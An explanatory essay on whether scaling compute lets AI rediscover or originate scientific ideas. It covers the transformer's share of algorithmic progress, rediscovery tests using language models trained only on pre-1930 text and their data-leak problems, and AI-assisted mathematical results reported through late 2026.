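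Most other changes since 2012 gave small gains that did not grow with scale. The main exception was a 2022 correction to the rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text, which gave a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 budgets. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 72 percent of it came from the transformer and most of the rest from the corrected rule. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had attributed only about 20 percent of nine years of gains to the transformer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), whose author disclaims expertise, gives an account similar to Gundlach's, in which the transformer was followed by perhaps another tenfold improvement in learning algorithms since 2018.

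If this is right, a developer can appear to make steady algorithmic progress without having any new ideas. Suppose it keeps one modern transformer design and only trains larger versions. The design's advantage over LSTMs would grow by about 63 percent a year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer would stay the same.

The extrapolation is the weak point because, as Epoch AI notes, it extends results from small experiments across about five orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale transformers but very little time on LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. Still, when Gundlach and colleagues varied the measured difference in scaling by 25 percent either way, the two main innovations in their analysis continued to account for most of the gain.

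### Whether abundant compute made the ideas findable

Inventing the transformer took little computation. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, added up the training runs in the original paper and got about 4 × 10^19 operations, on a single machine with eight graphics chips. That is about 300 times less than the 2023 compute budget that Gundlach and colleagues used. Barnett also examined 36 innovations behind two leading open models and found that about half had used no more compute than OpenAI used to train its 2019 model GPT-2.

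Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount rose about 2.5-fold a year. His totals leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, which could be most of the work. But they suggest that a lack of money for chips did not keep people from thinking of the transformer. A researcher with a modern computer in 2010 could have tested the idea if somebody had thought of it.

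Compute seems to have mattered more for recognising the idea's importance. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an innovation could do worse than existing methods in a small test but better in a large one, so a researcher without much compute would discard it. This may be the best argument that growing budgets uncover ideas. It also suggests that a company running many AI researchers on small experiments would be at a disadvantage, because the experiments could favour the wrong ideas.

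The transformer was hardly a conceptual revolution by the standards of physics. Attention already existed as an addition to older networks. The inventors' bold step was to remove the running summary those networks kept and rely on attention alone. They still trained the network by gradient descent. On the three-grade scale, the transformer was a new result, although an extremely valuable one.

The way people used it came closer to a revolution. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) counts at least four changes of paradigm in language modelling since 2018, beginning with the move from training a separate model for each task to giving one large model a few examples in its instructions. After that change, many researchers stopped asking how to build a good translator or question-answering system and started asking what a general model could already do. This fits Kuhn's description fairly well,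 on a small scale. OpenAI brought the change about largely by scaling up its existing method from GPT-2 to GPT-3, so this is good evidence that compute alone can change the questions a field asks. But people still had to notice what the larger model could do and see why it mattered.

Reinforcement learning on reasoning came next. A model writes out its working for a problem with a known answer, a program checks the result, and training makes the successful lines of working more likely. The principle was decades old and AlphaGo had already used it, but the starting model was now better. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at each problem. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, it will almost certainly fail all 64, and training has nothing to reinforce. If it succeeds once in 20, it has a 96 percent chance of at least one success. Compute-intensive pre-training made an old idea work on language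 models, where it would otherwise have failed.

The new training stage was cheap at first. In January 2025, Amodei wrote that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains (quoted in Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*). Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that early reasoning models gained about as much on three science and mathematics tests as they would have from a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of capability growth nearly doubled in 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But their best estimate puts the change in April, several months before OpenAI released the first reasoning model, and their method wrongly detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that had none.

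Letting a trained model think for longer is the least original of these changes, since chess programs have always played better with more time. Yet it depended on scale more clearly than the others did. In 2022 Google researchers reported that asking a language model to write out its steps generally helped only models with around 100 billion parameters, so nobody could have discovered the benefit by experiment before such models existed.

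### Whether AI still needs a new idea

People who expect present methods to be enough can point to this record. Whenever one way of using compute began to give smaller gains, developers found another, and the new methods were mostly old ones that had become practical. Amodei described reinforcement learning as a new paradigm that was still early on its own scaling curve. On this view, AI may need more engineering and more adjustments like these, but no new framework for thinking about learning.

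Yann LeCun disagrees. His development of convolutional networks in the 1980s contributed to one of Sutton's general methods. LeCun argues that a system trained to predict words won't learn how the physical world behaves or how to plan in it. He wants networks that predict an abstract summary of what will happen next and ignore unpredictable details. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a 2025 interview that the years of easy gains from scaling were ending and that AI was returning to an age of research. His main complaint was that models generalise much worse than people, even when the models have had far more practice.

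Sutton himself sides with the sceptics. He said in 2025 that language models imitate people instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions, and he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. His essay is therefore awkward support for scaling language models, since training on human writing is itself a way of building in human knowledge.

In *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, Duraisamy (2025) makes a related argument about science. He argues that with enough scaling, a model can learn any pattern in its training data, but it learns only correlations, while a scientist needs to know what happens when someone intervenes. For example, a record of barometer readings and storms doesn't show that moving the needle by hand leaves the weather unchanged. He concludes that AI for science needs new architectures with causal models and contact with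 experiments. He also describes the opposing view that abstract reasoning will emerge from enough scale and varied data.

The objection applies more to models that only read text than to the systems of 2026. A model that writes a program, runs it and learns from the error has acted and observed the result. But trials on a computer are fast and cheap, so this doesn't show that a model could learn as well from laboratory experiments.

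Recent results count against predictions that language models can't follow a long argument or adapt to anything new. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had scored 42 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems without tools. The answers were graded after the contest under Anthropic's own protocol. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* adds that the ARC Prize Foundation independently measured a roughly fourfold jump by the same model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player must work out by acting. Later models have scored higher. Sutskever's complaint was about how much practice a model needs compared with a person, which these scores don't measure.

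Progress has also remained uneven. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led its general index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable's 167. These gaps are small, and two companies training on different problems would produce the same pattern, though a sceptic might see it as poor generalisation.

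Neither side predicted the whole course of events. The leading models rely on reinforcement learning and longer thinking as well as on larger pre-training, which some had thought would be enough by itself. In mathematics and programming, old principles and a great deal of compute went much further than expected by those who thought a new theory of intelligence had to come first. LeCun and Sutskever could still be right that an idea is missing for what remains, such as learning a new job from a few weeks of experience. If so, how easily a machine could find that idea depends on how large it is. A change on the scale of the transformer might need only a few graphics chips to test, so a machine could try a great many such changes. A new framework for learning would be harder to find that way, because it might not score well on the tests that researchers now use to compare methods.

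## Tests of rediscovery by models without later knowledge

Researchers can test whether a language model rediscovers a known idea by training it only on text from before the discovery, describing the puzzles that scientists faced at the time, and seeing how far it gets. A model trained this way is called a vintage model. The tests use known ideas because nobody knows what idea AI may be missing, so nobody can test whether a machine would find it.

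To get a model without later knowledge, researchers have to build one from scratch, which is expensive. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues note in *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) that telling a modern model to answer as if it were living in an earlier year doesn't reliably remove what it learned about later years.

### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described the best-known version of this test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive something like general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He said a system that could do this would be an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

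A 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein had published the equivalence principle in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to calculate how much the Sun bends starlight. A model that had read everything up to the end of 1911 would already have the step that Zahavy thinks only people could supply. Finding the curved geometry and the final equations would still be difficult, but a test of Zahavy's argument would need a cutoff of 1906.

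A more detailed protocol, also called the Einstein test, appeared in May 2026. It works as follows:

1. The builders submit the system's design and training procedure to a team of testers.
2. A committee of experts chooses a historical breakthrough and collects everything people knew before it. The system can train on this collection and consult it again later.
3. The testers explain which problems were puzzling scientists at the time, without drawing attention to the clues that later turned out to matter.
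4. A team of experts acts as the system's research assistant. If the system asks for the result of an experiment, the team supplies it, provided someone could have done that experiment in the period. Otherwise the team says so, and the system may design an alternative, which the team then has to carry out.

The test ends when the system announces an answer or gives up. To pass, the system must produce a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or a better one.

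The research assistant is an answer to people like Kelly, who would object that a machine can't discover much by reading alone. But it could also give the machine more evidence than Einstein had. In 1911 he calculated that starlight passing the edge of the Sun would be deflected by 0.83 arcseconds, while general relativity predicts about 1.75. Astronomers tried to measure the deflection at the eclipses of 1912 and 1914, but bad weather and the outbreak of war stopped them. Since the measurement was possible in the period, a machine that requested it would get a result about twice Einstein's first figure.

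In another respect, the protocol is too strict, because the system fails if it asserts a wrong answer. Einstein would have failed in 1913, when he published a wrong theory two years before he found the right equations.

### Vintage models so far

No one has yet run the full protocol. The closest attempt is Michael Hla's project Machina Mirabilis. He trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion parameters, on about 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text from before 1900. He then gave it observations from the experiments that had led physicists to quantum theory and relativity. It produced isolated correct statements, including that light is made up of definite quantities of energy and that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, but it did not produce a theory.

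The statement about light is less impressive than it looks, because Newton thought that light consisted of particles and many books from before 1900 discuss his view. Einstein proposed more specifically in 1905 that the energy of each quantum of light is proportional to the light's frequency, which explains why faint violet light can knock electrons out of a metal when bright red light can't. Without that relation, the statement explains none of the experiments.

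In April, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) described a larger model in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters, and they trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including newspapers, scientific journals and patents. They suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935 or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers.

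Their first such experiment tested computer programming. They showed vintage models of several sizes a few short Python programs and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. Every correct answer was a single line or a small change to an example. In one case, the model was given a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places forward in the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. The vintage models did far worse than models trained on the web, though they improved slowly with size. Someone who had never heard of computers would also find this hard, but the examples supplied all the concepts.

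Luo, Shinnick and colleagues released TypewriterLM in June and describe it in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026). It is between the other two models in size. They trained it on about two and a half passes through 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They also compared the vintage models on multiple-choice questions from school science exams, taken from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, which is unrelated to Chollet's puzzles. The scores below are for the challenge's harder set.

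| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, a modern model | 2025 | 4 billion | 51.6% |

Most of the questions have four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25 percent, and GPT-1900 did no better. Some questions are unfair tests of a model without knowledge from after 1900, but many cover basic topics such as friction or the seasons. A model that can only guess at those seems unlikely to discover relativity.

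Levine and colleagues had planned to train a model comparable to GPT-3 by summer 2026. In September, Yakura and colleagues still listed talkie as one of the largest vintage models.

### Leaks from the future

When someone asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt, who was first elected in 1932, and listed some of the laws he signed. Levine and colleagues had tried to remove later documents by searching for anachronistic phrases, but the search missed some. Modern books can have the wrong date in a library catalogue, and old books can have modern introductions and footnotes. If a filter let through one token in 10,000, talkie's training text would contain 26 million tokens from after 1930, or about 260 books.

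Scanning creates further problems, because old text exists on paper and software has to read it from images of the pages. Levine and colleagues found that the most accurate modern systems tend to insert modern facts. Older software avoids this but makes so many mistakes that a model learns only 30 percent as efficiently as it would from text typed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raises this to about 70 percent.

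Builders can also leak modern knowledge into a model when they teach it to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues started talkie's conversational training with etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Anthropic's Claude to grade its replies. After this process, an earlier version replied in numbered lists, like a website. Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing TypewriterLM's example answers to contain only words from a passage written before 1914, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

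To check whether a cutoff has worked, Luo and colleagues measured how surprising a model finds the descriptions of historical events. If the model gives a description of n bytes the probability P, then

surprise = −log₂(P) / n

A byte is roughly one character, so a 100-character description with a probability of 2^−150 has a surprise of 1.5 bits per byte. For events from 1700 to 2025, vintage models' surprise rose after their cutoffs, while a modern model's surprise stayed fairly flat. This is good evidence that most later text is missing from the vintage models' training data. It doesn't rule out a few stray pages, which might be enough to spoil a test, because the main ideas of general relativity fit in an encyclopedia article.

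### Hints and hindsight

A tester can give away part of the answer by choosing which results to show the model, even if no modern documents leak. Suppose physicists had published 10,000 experimental results by 1900, and the tester shows the model only the five that led to the new theories. There are about 8 × 10^17 ways to choose five results from 10,000, so choosing those five could give the model almost 60 bits of guidance. By the search argument, that could shorten the search by a factor of nearly a billion billion.

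Some of that guidance would be fair, because physicists at the time also knew where the problems were. In a lecture in April 1900, Lord Kelvin described two "clouds" over physics. One was the failure to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, and the other was a theory of heat that gave wrong values for how much energy bodies absorb as they warm up. The first led to relativity, and quantum theory later resolved the second. A tester who gave the model Kelvin's lecture would be giving it information that any reader of the time could find. But Kelvin did not mention that all bodies fall equally fast, which Einstein used as his starting point for general relativity. Pointing the model to that fact would be a much bigger hint.

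The selection of documents that survive may itself give a model hints. In a Hacker News thread that began with a comment by eqmvii, Gwern asked how many of the old papers now available in digital form owe their survival to the later success of relativity, which their authors had come close to. If libraries kept Lorentz's papers and threw away those of forgotten rivals, a model trained on the remaining papers would start closer to the answer than a physicist of 1904.

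Hindsight also affects the people who judge the answers. If one answer in 200 contains, by chance, a sentence that resembles a later theory, a researcher who reads 1,000 answers will find about five. Those five mean little unless the researcher also reports how many answers contained equally confident claims that were wrong. A person who knows modern physics will also read a vague sentence generously, and may see Einstein's equivalence principle where the model has only written that a rising lift makes people feel heavier.

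Models' theories would be easier to judge if the test asked for numerical predictions. A theory of gravity should give the extra 43 arcseconds per century in the precession of Mercury's orbit and the 1.75 arcseconds by which the Sun bends starlight. Hall's altered exponent gives the first figure but not the second, and Nordström's theory gives neither. If a model calculated both from its own principles, the judges would have little to interpret.

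### Disguising the discovery

Another approach is to hide the subject of the question from a modern model. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's technical vocabulary, then ask language models to reconstruct the solution. This allows tests of the most capable models available, but those models were trained on the solution and may recognise a famous problem even with the names removed.

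*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much difference names can make. A model with 20 billion parameters was given two rival explanations and had to pick the one that reinterpreted the facts. In the disguised version, neutral labels replaced all the names, but the model was still given information on how well each explanation fitted the data. The model answered each question 12 times.

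| Rival explanations | With names | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Dark energy, or dust that dims distant stars | 67% | 42% |
| Relativistic mass, or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals, or ordinary crystals grown together | 100% | 50% |
| Two invented cases | 83% | 25% |
| All five cases | 87% | 48% |

Guessing would score 50 percent, so overall the model did very well with names and no better than chance without them. It seems to have remembered the right answers rather than judged the explanations. Relativity is the exception, perhaps because the model could judge that case, but more likely because the story is so famous that the model recognized it even in disguise. The experiment covers only five cases and a fairly small model, so a leading model of 2026 might do better.

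Testers can avoid the problem of memory by inventing a physics that appears in no book, for example one in which force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration. Researchers tried this with three leading models in 2026. In the most elaborate invented world, the models almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often calculated the wrong amount because they slipped back into ordinary physics. They had learned so much real physics that they struggled to reason without it, and a model asked to replace an established theory would have the same difficulty.

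### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Researchers can also train a model on simulated observations instead of text. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that learns to predict orbits, as Kepler did, also finds Newton's explanation for them. They simulated planets moving around suns under Newton's laws, recorded the positions at regular intervals, and trained a transformer to predict the next positions. The transformer made accurate predictions even for solar systems not in its training data.

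They then gave the model a small number of examples showing the force on a planet at points along its path. In Newton's theory the force between two bodies is

F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A model that had worked out something like Newton's mechanics should need only a few examples to learn this, but its predicted forces were poor. When Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for a formula that fitted the predictions, they got a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each group of solar systems they tried. The model had apparently learned a collection of separate tricks for predicting orbits.

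This supports the worry of Shalyt and colleagues that AI can predict well without finding an underlying theory. But the training never required the model to find one. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) traced much of the failure to the model's design and corrected it with three simple assumptions, two of which concern smoothness in space and continuity in time. The original transformer treated each small region of space as a separate symbol, so before training it encoded nothing about which regions were close together.

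The third assumption was that only the recent past matters. With a long record of positions, the model learned the shape of the whole orbit, which is Kepler's description. With a short record, it learned a law of force, which is Newton's. Some algebra suggests why. For a planet at position x, with a short time Δt between observations,

next x ≈ 2 × (current x) − (previous x) + a·(Δt)²

where a is the acceleration. Without any force, the planet would simply repeat its last step. If it was at 10 and is now at 12, it would go to 14, so if it arrives at 13.5 instead, a force must account for the missing 0.5. A model that sees only the last two positions has to learn how that correction depends on the distance to the sun, whereas one that sees the whole orbit can continue the ellipse.

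The deeper of the two descriptions came from a small change in the design that gave the model less information. Adding compute to the original design might never have led to it. But the three assumptions are general, and a program could try them without knowing any physics.

The researchers knew which law they hoped to see. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) raises this objection to rediscovery experiments in general, including earlier ones on the Sun-centred system. People who know the answer may unknowingly build it into the code or the choice of data, so a successful rediscovery doesn't guarantee that the method will find anything new. This is a fair criticism of both Li, Gu and Wu's experiment with Mars and the corrected transformer. It applies less to a vintage model trained on a whole library, because nobody chose each book with relativity in mind.

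### Why size matters

The failures of vintage models are very weak evidence about what compute can do, because the models are so small. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so training talkie's 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens took about 2 × 10^22 operations. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023, is about 1,000 times as large.

The limited supply of old text makes it hard to close the gap. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, a model should train on about 20 tokens for each parameter, so a trillion tokens would suit a model of 50 billion parameters and take 3 × 10^23 operations. Going through the text four times would allow a model four times as large and take 16 times the compute, which is still only about a quarter of the estimate for GPT-4. *Jak zbudować historyczny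 model językowy odporny na anachronizmy?* (Wilkowski, October 2026), a Polish article on building historical language models, still names the shortage of ready-to-use historical text as an obstacle to very large ones. An earlier cutoff leaves even less text. Using only English text also omits much of the physics that mattered, since Einstein published in German.

Modern developers make up for a shortage of text by training small models on explanations and worked solutions that larger models have written. The builder of a vintage model can't do this, because that material would be full of later knowledge. But the builder could have the model practise on old mathematics exams and use a program to check its answers. This would add compute without adding text, and it resembles the training that made recent models good at reasoning. A vintage model trained this way would be a much better test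 of the claim about scaling.

A comparison model would help testers interpret failures. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie with the same design and amount of compute, but on text from the web. The twin did better on standard tests on average, though its lead on tests of knowledge roughly halved when they left out questions that would be anachronistic in 1930. A tester could ask the twin to explain general relativity and work through a simple consequence. If the twin couldn't do that after reading about the theory, we couldn't learn anything about invention from talkie's failure to come up with it.

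Testing models of increasing size would be more informative than testing a single model, but only with a score that can show partial progress. If a model fails 1,000 times in a row, its chance of success could still be as high as 0.3 percent per attempt, which might be enough for a company that could make a million attempts. One possible score compares the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences that differ only in their physics, such as "a falling man feels no weight" and "a falling man feels his full weight". Suppose a small model assigns the false sentence 4,096 times the probability of the true one, a model ten times larger assigns it 512 times the probability, and the next one 64 times. The ratio falls by a factor of eight at each step, so two more steps at that rate would make the sentences equally likely. If the ratio stayed the same while the models got better at everything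 else, that would support the sceptics. But recognising a true sentence is easier than thinking of it, so even a steady improvement would only show that the idea was becoming less improbable under the models.

A test on a series of models of increasing size would also need to check for later text that leaked into the training data, because larger models memorize rare passages better. An early version of talkie with 7 billion parameters could give information about Roosevelt's presidency, and the version with 13 billion could also give information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the war. Testers could ask each model about facts that nobody could have worked out in advance, such as who won a later election. If scores on these questions rose with model size as fast as scores on physics, the larger models' gains in physics would probably come from leaked text rather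 than discovery.

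## What AI systems had discovered by late 2026

A tester can avoid leaked answers by giving a model a question that nobody has answered, and can then use the most capable models instead of small ones trained on old books. By early December 2026, AI systems had settled several famous open problems in mathematics. The findings that others had confirmed were new results, the lowest of the three grades of discovery, and nobody had identified a new framework in any of them. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November is the hardest to grade, because software has certified it but no person fully understands it yet.

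### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map uses addition and multiplication to turn the coordinates of one point into the coordinates of another. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map scales a tiny volume around each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map doesn't crush or fold space near any point. The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller put in its general form in 1939, was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can send every point back to where it started.

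In one dimension, the determinant is the slope of a graph. A polynomial with a constant slope is a straight line, such as y = 2x + 3, and x = (y − 3)/2 undoes it. The problem is much harder in higher dimensions. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that the famous mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner claimed proofs that contained subtle errors.

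In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had the company's model Claude Fable 5 work on the conjecture during the football World Cup final. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026), his friend Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem. The model found a map in three dimensions whose output coordinates are

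(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, so the map doubles every tiny volume and turns it into its mirror image. But it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), as a reader can check by hand. The map therefore has no inverse, and the conjecture is false. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the result with proof-checking software and extended it to every higher dimension. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

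Blind search could not have found this map. It consists of three polynomials in three variables, and the powers in each term add up to at most 7. Such a polynomial has up to 120 terms, so a search would have to choose 360 coefficients. Even if each coefficient could be only −1, 0 or 1, there would be more than 10^171 maps to try, and this one would not be among them because some of its coefficients are larger. Something must have narrowed the search, but Alpöge had not published his prompts or the model's output when Monash Lens described the result, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the narrowing was his or how much computation the model had used.

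### The unit-distance problem

Suppose someone places n points on a flat sheet so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with a spacing of 1, most points have 4 others at that distance. With a spacing of 1/5, most have 12, because 3² + 4² = 5² and so some diagonal steps also have length 1. In 1946 Paul Erdős showed that finer grids of this kind produce even more pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. Specifically, he conjectured that for any fixed exponent above 1, such as 1.01 or 1.001, the number of pairs is below n raised to that exponent once n is large enough.

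In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved this conjecture. The model used algebraic number theory, which studies number systems larger than the whole numbers. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) argues that an expert in that subject who had looked for a counterexample would probably have found one. But most mathematicians believed the conjecture and tried to prove it, and number theorists had no particular reason to work on a problem about points on a sheet.

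This looks like Don Swanson's fish oil discovery in a harder setting, since the relevant ideas were already published but nobody had combined them. It also shows how a model's broad knowledge can make up for a prior that favors the wrong answer. Most of what mathematicians had written about the problem would have encouraged a reader to trust the conjecture.

### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's laws of motion to fluids. Let u be the fluid's velocity at each point, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f any outside force. For a fluid of constant density, in suitable units,

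∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0

The term (u·∇)u describes how a moving fluid carries its own motion along, which can concentrate that motion in ever smaller regions. The term ν∇²u describes internal friction, which smooths out differences in speed. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof either that smooth flows in three dimensions always stay smooth or that they can break down.

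On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had proved that smooth solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. The proof describes a vortex that tightens and spins faster and faster while the fluid's total energy stays finite.

International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that OpenAI began with nearly 100 agents, which worked for about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI then ran about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours. They worked for a total of about 880,000 agent-hours, or a century, which is about 176 times the total for the Euler equations. The Navier–Stokes agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, half as many as in talkie's training text. Another model then took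 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean.

The Lean check gives mathematicians confidence that the proof is correct, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) says that the problem has "apparently been settled" and that the institute will deliberately not rush its own evaluation. The institute's rules require publication in a journal followed by at least two years of scrutiny, as Dagens PS's *AI-beviset för Riemannhypotesen håller* explains.

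It is less clear how much help the agents had. OpenAI says it started on 1 September after hearing a rumour that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. Even a rumour helps, because it suggests that the problem can be solved and what answer to expect. Buckmaster and Alpöge alleged that OpenAI had also obtained their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

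On 20 November the two men published a stronger claim, that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force (f = 0). According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*, the proof depends on a numerical certificate they had not yet released, and nobody outside their team had reported checking it by late November.

### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is for a computer to find even approximate answers to certain problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

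A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the error, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

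At the end of November, about 42 percent of the main results had a proof in Lean. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to turn out correct or repairable, but also expects errors, some possibly serious. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found only seven relevant.

The release suggests that new results now take little computation. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If every family answers one of the 4,000 problems, the model succeeded about 9 percent of the time. If the failed attempts also took three hours each, each success required about 32 hours in total, which is still very little for a research result. Two of the most striking claims, one about the zeta function and one about the Hodge conjecture, were exceptions to the standard procedure, and people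 edited the zeta paper for readability, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős run, which reported its failures as well as its successes, had less encouraging results. On a fixed budget, AI solved 2 of 68 problems. Across all attempts, the total reportedly reached 5. Those attempts cost more than $220,000, an average of more than $44,000 per solution. More compute therefore produced a few more solutions but left 63 problems unsolved. Epoch's success rate isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's, because OpenAI chose its own problems and used a different model.

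### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 78,498 prime numbers below one million. A formula by Carl Friedrich Gauss gives about 78,627, an error of 129. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann showed that how large such errors can get depends on where a function called the zeta function equals zero. The function's inputs are complex numbers, which can be drawn as points on a plane. Riemann conjectured that all the zeros, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, lie on the vertical line whose first coordinate is one-half.

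If he was right, the error in the count of primes below x is never more than

√x · ln x / 8π

for any x above 2,657. Below one million the error can be at most about 550. Below a trillion it can be at most about 1.1 million, out of 37.6 billion primes.

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis. He chose to adapt a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov had used on an analogue of the problem in a different number system, and he steered the work towards a simpler version that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced me", he wrote, and supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. In a footnote quoted by Hindustan Times, he warned that his own summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense".

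The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that two organisations that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics certified both the proof and the statement it proves on 21 November. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team soon compressed the proof to about 76,000 lines. At 50 lines a page, that would be about 1,500 pages, which is long, but a group of specialists could study it.

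The proof also establishes one of OpenAI's October claims, that the zeta function has no zeros whose first coordinate is above 7/8. This follows if all the nontrivial zeros have a first coordinate of 1/2, whether or not OpenAI's own argument is sound.

### Proteins, enzymes and gravity

AlphaFold is still the best-known discovery tool in natural science. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, classes it as specialised scientific AI, sophisticated but confined to one well-defined task that biologists had set decades earlier. It produces enormous numbers of new results, but it doesn't explain how a protein chain reaches its final shape or give biologists a new principle of folding.

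Credit for a more recent result, a novel enzyme system, is in dispute. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover the system. *The New York Times* then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied it for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group's account is right, people supplied the question and much of the evidence, and it is uncertain whether Claude added the decisive step or only put the group's findings together.

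In physics, a system of cooperating agents called Denario looked for the hidden symmetries that keep certain modified theories of gravity free of a mathematical defect known as ghosts. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system found them without further help. This work is closer to theory than AlphaFold's, but it was a controlled demonstration in which people chose the theories and knew what kind of answer they wanted.

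### Known techniques or new ideas

Schneier on Security's August essay sorted that summer's mathematical results into counterexamples, such as the Jacobian map, and new applications of known techniques, such as the unit-distance result. The essay found no case in which an AI had developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem, though its guess was that this would happen sooner rather than later.

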